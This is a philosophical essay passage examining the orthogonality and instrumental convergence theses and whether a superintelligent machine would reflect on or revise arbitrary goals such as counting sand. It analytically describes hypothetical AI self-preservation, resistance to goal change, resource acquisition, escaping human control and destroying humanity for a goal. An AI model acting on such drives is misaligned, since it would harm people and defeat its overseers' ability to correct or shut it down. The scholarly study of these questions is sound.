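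Bostrom makes a similar reply about morality. Suppose there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. A machine might still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking the faculty needed to understand those facts fully. This reply makes the orthogonality thesis hard to refute, partly because Bostrom defines intelligence without reference to moral understanding. An opponent would have to show that a mind can't become good at planning without also acquiring that understanding, or that the understanding would override every other desire.

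### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version at greater length. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be less efficient could hardly have become highly intelligent with that goal, and an agent that takes twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

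Armstrong first argues that such agents are possible, whether or not anyone could build them. He starts with Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical agent that pursues whatever reward signal it receives as well as any agent could, up to a constant. No computer could run AIXI. But Armstrong imagines asking an agent like it, with the goal of counting sand, to design a machine that could exist in our world and would count sand as well as possible. If it can succeed, an intelligent sand counter can exist. Someone who denies this has to say that there is a goal for which no designer, however brilliant, could produce a capable machine, and that a human society with huge resources and a million years would also fail. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, which they are for a goal like counting sand.

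Next he argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any of an extremely wide range of goals. Some designs keep the utility function separate, so a programmer could replace it with another. For other designs, he points to the variety of human motives, including those of saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants." A machine modeled on people could presumably have any goal that a person has had.

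Armstrong extends the range with a thought experiment. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. He then imagines gunman and victim as parts of one program, in which a simple part checks progress on the task and a clever part wants to avoid punishment. The whole program pursues the task intelligently. One could object that the clever part has not adopted the task as a final goal and would escape the gunman if it could. Armstrong replies that a part resembling a human would soon make the task its own. This reply is a guess about psychology, but his argument from the range of human motives doesn't depend on it.

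Last, he considers two ways the thesis might fail for AI that surpasses humans. The first, *incompleteness*, is that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. The second, *convergence*, is that every such superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals. Against convergence, he points out that designers with a goal of their own would try to prevent the AI from ending up with a different one. An AI improving itself would also have reason to prevent this, since losing its present goal would make it less likely to achieve that goal. Convergence would have to happen despite all these efforts, including those of designers who knew about it in advance. He also asks why a designer's failure should produce the same few goals each time instead of a wider variety. He concedes that his argument works less well against incompleteness.

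Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. If someone could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary machine whose goal is to count sand. The machine would query the oracle about the result of each possible action and choose the one that led to the most complete count. Together they would be a superintelligent sand counter. To avoid this conclusion, an opponent has to hold that no one could build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

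In an earlier draft, posted online as *General purpose intelligence*, he claimed that humans could build human-level AI "with any goal." In the published version, he claims this only for an extremely broad spectrum of goals, and he adds that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents humans could build but don't prove it. He also wrote in the draft that he wanted people who assume a smart enough AI would work out the right morality to give arguments for that view.

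### Possible, easy and likely

Armstrong argues against the claim that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals, whatever its designers did to prevent it. Many believers in convergence don't need a claim this strong. They could agree that it is false and still expect most such systems to have similar goals, because the fact that many goals are possible doesn't make them equally likely.

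To know what goals such systems are likely to have, we would need to know who builds them and how. Most developers don't want to harm people, and if humane goals are no harder to give a machine than other goals, most machines may have them. If the easiest way to build a capable mind is to copy a human brain or repeat something like human evolution, human motives may come with it. Or it may be hard to learn to predict people without acquiring some concern for them. Even if all of this is true, a superintelligent sand counter is still possible somewhere on Bostrom's graph.

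Bostrom warns that a combination of intelligence and goal may be possible in principle but very hard to produce in practice. He thinks it is probably easier to build a machine that cares only about digits of pi than one with human-like values, because the pi goal is much simpler. If so, ease of building would favor simple goals, while the intentions of most developers would favor humane ones. The orthogonality thesis doesn't determine which influence is stronger.

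The argument from meaning is about what any purely logical agent must do, so one possible agent that reasons well and keeps counting sand is enough to refute it. Armstrong's first step therefore matters most here, and it is also his strongest. The claim that the machines we actually build will probably come to care about what we care about is a different one, and the possibility of a sand counter is almost no evidence against it.

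### Agreement about means

Bostrom does expect one kind of convergence, because some things will usually help an agent get what it wants, whatever that is. A machine that still exists next year can keep working toward its goal, so it has a reason to survive. It has similar reasons to keep its goal from being changed, to think better, to improve its technology and to acquire materials and energy. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and he expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognizing such reasons.

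These reasons do not apply to every agent. A program that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy. An agent with a trustworthy adviser may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Gathering resources may use up more than it brings in, especially for an agent with poor technology or strong competitors.

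Humans and the agents in Bostrom's argument may both value life, knowledge and prosperity without sharing an outlook. Humans often value these things for their own sake, and the agents need not. Suppose the sand counter can finish by a method that leaves it intact and has a 90 percent chance of success, or by one that burns out its circuits on the last scoop and has a 95 percent chance. If it wants only the finished count, it chooses the method that destroys it, because it valued survival only as a means to finish counting. Armstrong makes the same point about cooperation, which an agent would drop once it no longer served the agent's purpose.

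Wanting the same means can also set agents against each other. A hospital and a paperclip factory both need steel and electricity, so they compete for them in a shortage. Bostrom imagines a machine that calculates digits of pi and treats people well because it depends on them. If it found that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would do that instead.

Even a machine that wants knowledge may have no reason to find out whether its goal is worth pursuing. In the standard models that Bostrom cites, the value of a piece of information is the expected utility of the agent's best choice with it minus that of its best choice without it. Suppose the counter can find out whether counting sand is objectively worthwhile. It wants the count for its own sake, so it will go on counting whatever the answer is. The information is therefore worth nothing to it, and if finding out takes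 a week, it loses a week of counting.

Asking what the count is *for* can have instrumental value. Imagine a machine whose final goal is to give the ministry what it needs, which is equally likely to be an exact count or a quick estimate. Supplying the right one has a utility of 1, and supplying the wrong one has a utility of 0. The machine's expected utility is 0.5 if it guesses and 1 if it asks first, so asking is worth 0.5 to it.

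In these models, the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom notes that some agents might, and that an agent could have a final goal about what its goals should be. Such agents would have a reason to investigate their purpose even if the answer had no other use. The probe in *Star Trek* is an example, because its goal is to learn everything that can be learned, including whether there is any point in doing so.

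## Whether rationality itself rules out some ends

Decision theory takes an agent's preferences as given and requires only that they be consistent. Many philosophers think rationality requires more. Some, following Kant, argue that an agent can't be rational about means unless it also regards its ends as worth pursuing. Others think a few ends are irrational in themselves, however consistently someone pursues them. If these philosophers are right, a purely logical machine whose goal is to count sand might have to give it up, even if there were no moral truths for it to discover.

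### Korsgaard's argument from means to ends

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997, starts with a rule that hardly anyone disputes, which is that we should take the means to our ends. Philosophers usually argue about whether practical reason requires anything else, such as morality or prudence. She asks why we have to follow even this rule. Her argument has roughly five steps:

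1. A rule is a requirement only if an agent can break it.
2. If an agent's end is simply whatever moves it most at the time, it can't break the rule about means except by mistake.
3. So having an end must involve a commitment to it, which means regarding it as worth pursuing even when something else is more tempting.
4. An agent can regard an end as worth pursuing only if some principle favors adopting it.
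5. So there can't be a requirement to take the means to our ends unless there are also requirements about which ends to have.

Korsgaard's *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) distinguishes mistakes from real irrationality. Someone who makes a martini with white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka has the facts wrong, but her action makes sense given what she believes. Suppose instead that you want to save a bad tooth and know that only a dentist can save it, but you stay at home because you are afraid of the drill. You have the facts right. But if your end is whatever moves you most, your end must have been to avoid the drill, and staying at home achieved it. On this view, nobody who knows the facts ever fails to take the means to their end. "You ought to see a dentist" would only predict what you would do if you understood your situation, and would not recommend anything. *The Groundless Normativity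 of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) takes up the same worry about Humean theories, comparing their rules to the orders of a king who commands only what would happen anyway.

Korsgaard's solution is that choosing an end involves more than being drawn to it. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) calls this a normative interpretation of choice. When you choose to save the tooth, you endorse saving it as something you have reason to do. Fear may then move you more strongly without changing your end, so if you stay at home, you fail by your own standards. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes that the rule about means "cannot stand alone," because it does not bind someone who sees no reason to pursue the end.

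The first three steps describe human weakness well, but a follower of Hume can resist the fourth. You may care about your teeth for years and fear the drill for an hour. Your steadier preference then sets a standard you can fail to meet, without any principle about the value of teeth. A more radical Humean can give up the requirement altogether. Finlay (2009) discusses skepticism about the instrumental norm itself in *Against All Reason*. Rationalists object that anyone who says we ought to take the means to our ends relies on a norm that no desire supplies. A skeptic can answer that "you ought to see a dentist" states only a fact about what would save the tooth.

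Even if all five steps are sound, they don't establish which ends rationality requires. Korsgaard traces the authority of both instrumental and moral reasons to autonomy, an agent's capacity to govern itself by its own principles. But an agent might govern itself by the principle of counting every grain of sand on Boracay. To rule out that principle, she needs a further argument about what self-governing agents must value.

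Korsgaard's lecture also warns against skipping such an argument. People sometimes say that an addict doesn't "really want" heroin. She replies that in one familiar sense he obviously does, and that people who say "really" here are relying on an unstated belief about what it is rational to want. Someone who insists that a superintelligence couldn't really want to count sand may be relying on a similar belief.

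### Enoch's shmagent and the machine that only calculates

Korsgaard is a *constitutivist*, someone who derives the requirements of reason from what it is to be an agent. Similarly, a chess player has to move the bishop diagonally, because anyone who moved it another way would no longer be playing chess. But the rules of chess don't show that you should play chess rather than a similar game in which the bishop moves more freely.

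Enoch (2006) raises the same difficulty about agency in *Agency, shmagency*. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being that lacks some feature agency requires but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If a constitutivist told the shmagent that it wasn't really acting, it could agree and carry on as before. To criticize the shmagent, the constitutivist would have to show that there is a reason to be an agent, and she can't get that reason from the definition of an agent.

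Some constitutivists reply that we can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents, since even asking whether to be an agent is something an agent does. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) holds that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where agency's norms get their authority, and that the objection is much weaker than they think. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

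These replies may be enough to defend constitutivism as an account of people, who ask what they have reason to do, but they help less with a machine that never asks. The sand counter chooses its fast method because 0.6 is greater than 0.4. It need not regard the count as worthwhile or feel bound to choose the larger number. Suppose a faulty circuit makes it start on the slow method, and a monitoring program compares the two numbers, detects the error and switches methods. The counter has failed to meet a standard and corrected itself without judging the value of sand. Korsgaard could reply, perhaps rightly, that the standard has no authority for the counter and merely causes it to change course, but the counter will still finish the count.

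So her argument gives only limited support to premise 3, that a purely logical agent does not pursue what it cannot justify. The argument may apply to a machine that chooses its ends by asking what it has reason to do, but it doesn't apply to one that simply calculates and acts. Calling that machine a shmagent doesn't change what it does. A very capable machine might need something like self-government, perhaps to keep to a long plan when its aims conflict. But that would be a discovery about how minds work, which an argument about the authority of reasons can't establish.

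### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pleasures or pains on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be his and that the calendar is only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational, because the day of the week gives the man no reason to care less about his agony.

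Part of what is wrong with him is a familiar inconsistency over time. On Monday he would pay $20 to exchange the mild operation on Wednesday for the agonizing one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay another $20 to change back, which leaves him with his original appointment and $40 less. But at any one moment his preferences can satisfy all the axioms of decision theory, as long as we count agony on a Tuesday and agony on a Wednesday as different outcomes. To rule out his preferences, we need the kind of rule that Broome's challenge called for, about which differences are worth caring about. Parfit's answer is that a difference in the day of the week is not worth caring about.

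A rule against arbitrary lines is more modest than a list of worthwhile ends, because it applies only to how the man divides up something he already cares about. Parfit has a similar case of a man who cares greatly about people less than a mile away and little about anyone farther off. The sand counter may also be drawing an arbitrary line when it counts the sand on Boracay and ignores the sand on Panay, the larger island next to it. If arbitrary lines are irrational, perhaps it should count the sand on every beach on Earth, though it would then still be counting sand. The rule also needs some limit, because a mother who cares more about her own child than about the child next door draws a line too, and few of us think she is irrational.

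In a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures on the sources of morality, Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula knows the facts, plans well, and wants above all to make other people suffer, an aim that doesn't draw an arbitrary line. Korsgaard had argued in the lectures that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity, meaning his capacity to set ends, and must therefore value the humanity of others. Caligula seems to be a counterexample, because he can prize his own power to choose while seeing other people only as material for his cruelty.

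She answers that reasons are public by nature, so Caligula can't treat his own humanity as a source of reasons and deny that anyone else's is. But someone who finds him coherent would dispute that, and it is hard to find a step where he contradicts himself. Gibbard can still call Caligula's aim irrational. On Gibbard's theory, to call something rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it, so in criticizing Caligula we would be expressing our norms, not pointing out a flaw in his logic.

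### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street accepts what these examples seem to imply. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that such characters, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", really do have the reasons their values imply, because any agent's reasons depend on what follows from its own values, given the facts. On this view, Caligula does not go wrong simply by wanting to torture someone, but he would if he thought he had conclusive reason to torture a prisoner, knew that he needed the key to the dungeon, and saw no reason to get it. Street doesn't ask us to approve of him or leave him alone, because our own values give us reason to stop him.

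Street also explains why the cases seem absurd. Philosophers describe them in a sentence or two, so we tend to imagine an ordinary person with one inexplicable quirk, and we suspect he must be confused. A being who really had these values would differ from us in many other ways. She thinks that once we fill in those differences, we will see a very alien creature rather than a person making a mistake.

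This explanation fits the sand counter, which was never an ordinary person with a quirk. It is less convincing for pain. However much detail we add to Parfit's story, the man will spend Tuesday in agony and wish he had chosen otherwise, and many readers will think this gives him a reason on Monday to choose differently. Street can reply that those readers are consulting their own values, which include concern for all their future days. Parfit would say they are recognizing something about agony that the man has missed. Both can explain the readers' reaction, so it doesn't settle which of them is right.

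The disagreement matters less than it seems to for predicting what an agent will do. If Parfit is right, the man has a decisive reason to choose the operation on Wednesday. He will still choose Tuesday, because Parfit has described him as someone who doesn't respond to such reasons. The same is true of Caligula. The argument from meaning works only if this kind of irrationality interferes with an agent's planning or troubles the agent enough to make it change, and in these examples it does neither.

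### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that a mind could be clever enough to escape human control and yet never question what it is doing. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both but think "intelligence" changes meaning between them. People who expect machines to escape our control imagine a mind like ours with greater abilities, which Müller and Cannon call *general intelligence*. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, or skill in finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow.

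Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier works out how to carry out an order and stay alive. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. Like the general, an adult who lets a small child win at chess remembers why they are playing. A chess machine becomes dangerous only if it can look beyond the board, for instance to its electricity supply. Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a machine that can do this from questioning the goal of winning.

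They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On the usual picture, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly could not come to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. They find this boundary between what it can and can't think arbitrary.

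Consistency, at least, seems to be misclassified. A Go machine with circular preferences could lose by its own standards, like the job candidate in Gustafsson's story, so it has an instrumental reason to avoid them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) points out that "accessible" is ambiguous when applied to the other thoughts. It could mean that a machine can consider whether a statement is true, or that it can conclude that the statement is true. A superintelligent machine can consider anything we can, but it won't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Likewise, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go," it will correctly deny that keeping a promise is better when the promise has no effect on the game. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments," it can agree that sparing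 humanity is better without caring about that.

Müller and Cannon list four ways to defend the orthogonality thesis for a general intelligence. Such a mind might be unable to reflect on its goals, or might be able to but never do so. It might reflect on its goals without revising them, or revise them without acting on the change. Müller and Cannon reject all four defenses because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

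Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals and would act on any revision, since its goals are by definition what it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals, but he expects it to revise them rarely, because it would need a criterion for comparing goals and would use the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to switch to the goal of preserving ecosystems would choose whichever goal it expected to produce more paperclips.

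A paperclip maximizer would occasionally adopt a new final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that captures the maximizer and orders it to take up ecosystem preservation. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer obeys because that will lead to more paperclips. It has examined and replaced its final goal using only instrumental intelligence, which Häggström thinks is the only kind that either premise requires.

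His reply answers the charge of ambiguity. A machine can be able to think about ethics and still have a goal unrelated to ethics, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. Examining a goal may still tend to undermine it, as Müller and Cannon expect. They are probably right that a person brought up to count sand could reflect on this and stop. But people have many goals and often revise one in the light of another. The adult lets the child win because she cares more about the child than about chess. We can't infer from her example what an agent with a single goal would do.

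Häggström suggests that human flexibility may be a sign of confusion rather than greater intelligence. He thinks people are so concerned with the meaning of life because they can't see clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. The sand counter would have no such difficulty, because its final goal is clear. But this explanation assumes that a final goal can stay fixed while an agent reasons about it, and Häggström admits that his argument is a little circular here. If there were a moral truth that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, there might be no stable paperclip maximizers. Armstrong pointed out to him that there are also possibilities in between, in which reflection leads machines to one of several stable goals, depending on the goals they started with.

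Müller and Cannon anticipate the defense that no goal is better than any other, and complain that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor argued for this assumption. Häggström thinks this is a straw man, since he is skeptical about objective moral truth but still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. The orthogonality thesis doesn't need the assumption anyway, because Bostrom meant it to hold even if there are moral facts. Müller and Cannon do accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if someone designed or used it badly.

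### Whether knowledge and values can come apart

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen argues that intelligence and goals are independent only in mathematical models. Classical decision theory uses one set of variables for what an agent knows and another for what it prefers. In living things, he says, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive. An animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness tends to go with poison. The taste both evaluates the berry and predicts what would happen if the animal ate it. Vision works similarly, picking out dangers and opportunities and largely ignoring the background.

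Heylighen thinks that any intelligence needs values of this kind to judge what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could evaluate them all. AI researchers call this the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out what one can safely ignore. Heylighen concludes that a machine trying to derive every decision from one utility function would face too many possibilities to evaluate. People avoid this by having many partly conflicting values, which apply in different circumstances and limit one another.

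He thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid it by learning from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible, absorbing human values in the process. He is confident that a language model asked to maximize paperclip production would never propose making paperclips out of people. This is a prediction about particular systems, so their behavior can prove it wrong.

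His argument about what is possible, though, assumes that pursuing a single final goal requires an exhaustive search. AlphaZero, a program that Müller and Cannon mention, plays Go at a superhuman level with no aim beyond the game. It does not examine every sequence of moves, because it has learned which moves deserve attention. In Heylighen's terms, it has values that filter out what is irrelevant, but those values serve the goal of winning. A sand counter could learn to notice tides and ignore sunsets in the same way. It would need far more filters than a game program does, and it might have to acquire them while learning about the beach. Its knowledge and values would then have developed together, but its final goal would still be to count sand.

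Co-evolution is more useful for judging which minds are likely. If the practical way to give a machine good judgment is to train it on what people have written, capable machines may acquire many human values along with human knowledge. A single-minded sand counter could then be much harder to build than we would expect from its place on Bostrom's graph. But Heylighen also warns that AI agents that can copy themselves with variations could evolve values that conflict with ours. They might compete with us for electricity, and their intelligence would make them more dangerous than a computer virus. Their knowledge and values would have evolved together, as ours did, but without leading them to the ends that humans find meaningful.

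## Whether a superior intellect would find moral truth and follow it

Parfit's man keeps booking his operations for Tuesdays because he doesn't respond to the reason against it. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, may expect a mind far more capable than ours to respond to such reasons. On this view, if sand isn't worth counting, a superintelligent counter should notice that, as it would notice an error in its tide tables, and do something more worthwhile instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known for his warnings about AI, believed something like this early on. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), describe a similar unspoken assumption that today's AI systems become more moral as they perform better.

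### Five premises

Written out in full, the realist's argument has five premises:

1. There are truths about what is worth pursuing, and they don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. A superior intellect would find them.
3. Judging that something is worth pursuing brings some motivation to pursue it.
4. That motivation would outweigh the goals the agent already had.
5. The truths match what humans find meaningful.

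The conclusion is that a superior intellect would come to pursue the ends humans find meaningful, whatever goal it began with. Premises 3 and 4 supply the link between discovery and motivation that the argument from meaning lacked.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If there are no moral truths, the sand counter has nothing to discover. If there are some but reasoning can't reach them, it may understand the tides perfectly and never learn that its count is a waste of time. If it learns this but the discovery doesn't motivate it, it will keep counting. A weak motivation might not be enough either. Someone who thinks she ought to give a month's salary to charity can feel some motivation to do it and still book a holiday instead. And even if the counter does stop counting and follow the moral truth, that truth might be that the universe should contain as many crystals as possible.

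Each of the five premises can look likely while the conclusion does not. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The machine might still end up with humane goals for another reason, such as its builders having given it those goals.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a forum post, argues that if there are moral truths, superintelligent agents will probably be moral. Its reasoning is that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. The post concedes that a paperclip maximizer is still a possible mind, and that other motives could outweigh a moral belief, so even a perfectly rational agent might not be moral. One commenter replied that each step describes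 only a tendency of unknown strength, so the steps together don't show that the conclusion is likely.

### Whether intelligence brings moral knowledge

Realists often compare moral truths with mathematical ones. Numbers can't be observed, yet any mind that could outwit humanity would surely know calculus. Natural selection didn't shape people to do calculus, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which they took much further than survival required. If that ability can discover facts about numbers, it may also be able to discover facts about value. We can imagine a mind that is brilliant at everything except that it denies evolution, but we wouldn't expect to meet one. A superintelligence that never realized that maximizing paperclips was pointless may be just as unlikely.

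A mathematician who assumes something false can often find the mistake by deriving a contradiction from it, but the values of Gibbard's Caligula seem to be consistent. If several sets of values are consistent and fit all the facts, a mind that only removes inconsistencies will end up with a tidier version of the values it started with. It would need some further ability to find the true set, and it isn't obvious that learning to predict tides or win wars would develop that ability.

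Human history might show whether intelligence and moral insight go together. In a summary of his article *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. The physicist Werner Heisenberg was perhaps the most striking exception. This suggests a link, but many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and in danger, so their departure is weak evidence about how intellect affects conscience.

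The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more systematic case, which Dung discusses in the article. Railton suggests that people's ability to notice what matters morally develops together with their ability to notice what matters for understanding the world, and that each depends on the other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If the same is true of machines, it might be hard to remove a highly intelligent system's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton claims only that superintelligences may normally be moral, not that every possible one would be.

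Dung replies that this confuses moral understanding with moral motivation. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers. Bostrom himself wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, insofar as ethics is a matter of thinking. But Dung, like Häggström, thinks a paperclip maximizer would normally keep its goal whatever it knew about ethics, just as a football player who wants his team to win has reason not to start wanting the other side to win.

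People do revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would be different. He suggests that our real final goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since a hunger striker still wants to eat but has put something else first. He also suggests that people and machines may get their goals in different ways. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a programmer chooses a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. Dung says a system can learn to be excellent at earning almost any reward, including rewards for doing something pointless in a video game. He leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could solve a wide range of real-world problems.

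Dung thinks an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals, and that the argument from linked abilities doesn't attempt this. But Railton writes of being "responsive" to ethical considerations, which could mean caring about them as well as recognizing them. If a machine could learn to understand people only by coming to care about them, Railton would have what Dung asks for. The evidence from psychopaths is too slight to show this, because psychopaths are human and learn about others in a human way. A machine might learn to predict the fishermen of Boracay as it learns to predict the weather, without caring about them.

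### The amoralist

A realist might use *motivational internalism* to connect knowing what is right with caring about it. On this view, sincerely judging an act right brings some motivation to do it. If internalism is true, moral truths exist, and a superintelligence knows them, then it seems it must be motivated to act morally.

Häggström treated moral realism as a possible weakness of Bostrom's theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). He later gave the name *Moral Realism Tall Order* to three claims that would together defeat the theory: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent who knows it is compelled to act on it. Häggström remarks that such a universe would be beautifully benign, because the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of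 matter would work for the good. He is skeptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability above zero.

Dung points out that philosophers take its premises seriously. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 percent of those who specialize in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned toward moral realism. About 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism, and about 45 percent toward its opposite, externalism. These figures don't show how many hold both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

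Many internalists also claim only that moral judgments motivate people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. But Dung is willing to assume the strong version, that a sincere moral judgment always motivates whoever makes it, and he argues that even this wouldn't make a superintelligence moral.

His test case is the *amoralist*, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives other people wise advice, but has no inclination to do what she says one ought to do. Externalists use her as a counterexample, because she seems to make moral judgments that don't move her. Strong internalists can agree that such people exist, and deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do these things. Perhaps she uses "ought" only to report what other people call right, or lacks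 some concept that the rest of us have.

Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what moral knowledge will cause an agent to do. Bachelors are unmarried by definition, but telling a married man this won't make him single. In the same way, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitation. Strong internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

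The realist could answer that a machine that can't make sincere moral judgments has failed to grasp a truth that a superior intellect would grasp. But internalism makes it harder to show that the machine would find this truth. If a moral belief includes motivation by definition, a mind could know every other fact and still lack the belief. If it doesn't, the mind can acquire the belief just by reasoning, but may not care. The realist needs a reason to think that the professor lacks a kind of intelligence, and that this lack would also make her worse at other things. Railton's hypothesis is the best candidate. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists, but if they have the deficits Railton describes, they aren't good examples of people who understand morality perfectly and don't care.

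Even an agent that makes sincere moral judgments may not act on them. Suppose the counter assigns a utility of 1 to finishing its count and, because it sincerely judges that it ought to help the fishermen, a utility of 0.3 to helping them. If it can't do both, it will count. Häggström avoids this problem by requiring that moral knowledge *compel* the agent. Most internalists make a much weaker claim, so we can infer little from internalism's popularity about how many philosophers would accept the Tall Order.

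### Petersen on learning a final goal

Dung's football player already knows which team he supports. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) argues that a superintelligence may not start with a goal that definite. Petersen starts from the practical problem that nobody can fully specify a complex goal in advance, and his argument doesn't depend on moral facts that motivate whoever learns them.

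The goal "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometers long, or ones so flimsy that they would snap at once. It also leaves open whether a paperclip counts if it could never hold any paper, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. The programmers can settle some of these questions beforehand, but many will remain, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

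Petersen sees an apparent obstacle, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, it must be measuring that goal against some further standard, which looks like its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to value good company over money, we think his values have changed and he is better for it. We could say he wanted happiness all along, but "happiness" is too vague to guide his choices.

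Petersen proposes that people work out vague ends by making them fit with one another and with what they believe. The standard is *coherence*, which is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. For example, a machine whose goal both required and prohibited paperclips under 20 nanometers would have to resolve the conflict.

Petersen then builds up to ethics in several steps. A coherent agent's goals, he argues, have to fit together over time. Street imagined a woman, Hortense, who shares the indifference of Parfit's man and may have to hire thugs to drag her to the operation she booked for a Tuesday. Petersen thinks she is more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

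The boundaries between agents are even less clear for software, which can copy and merge itself. Bostrom suggested that we might then tell agents apart by their goals, which continue through many copies in what he calls "teleological threads." A paperclip maximizer would care whether its successors shared its goal, but not whether they were later stages of itself or separate machines. Petersen adds that it would also see that its designers meant it to pursue their goals, just as it means its successors to pursue its own. It would therefore try to work out why its designers wanted paperclips, and make useful ones.

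Even if the designer is a mad scientist who wants to take revenge on a former boss by turning everyone into paperclips, other people shaped her goals, and the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and theirs. So it would look for a goal that fits as well as possible with the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

This is a better reply to Dung than the arguments from realism, because a machine can't protect a goal it hasn't finished working out. The reply is weakest where the machine turns to its designers. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop can know exactly what they wanted and still become a dentist. Similarly, the sand counter might ask the ministry whether crushed coral counts as sand, since the ministry chose the word, without caring why the ministry wants the figure. The designers' intentions are evidence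 of what the machine's goal is, but Petersen needs the machine to adopt those intentions. He can't derive this from coherence alone, since he agrees that a coherent Caligula seems possible.

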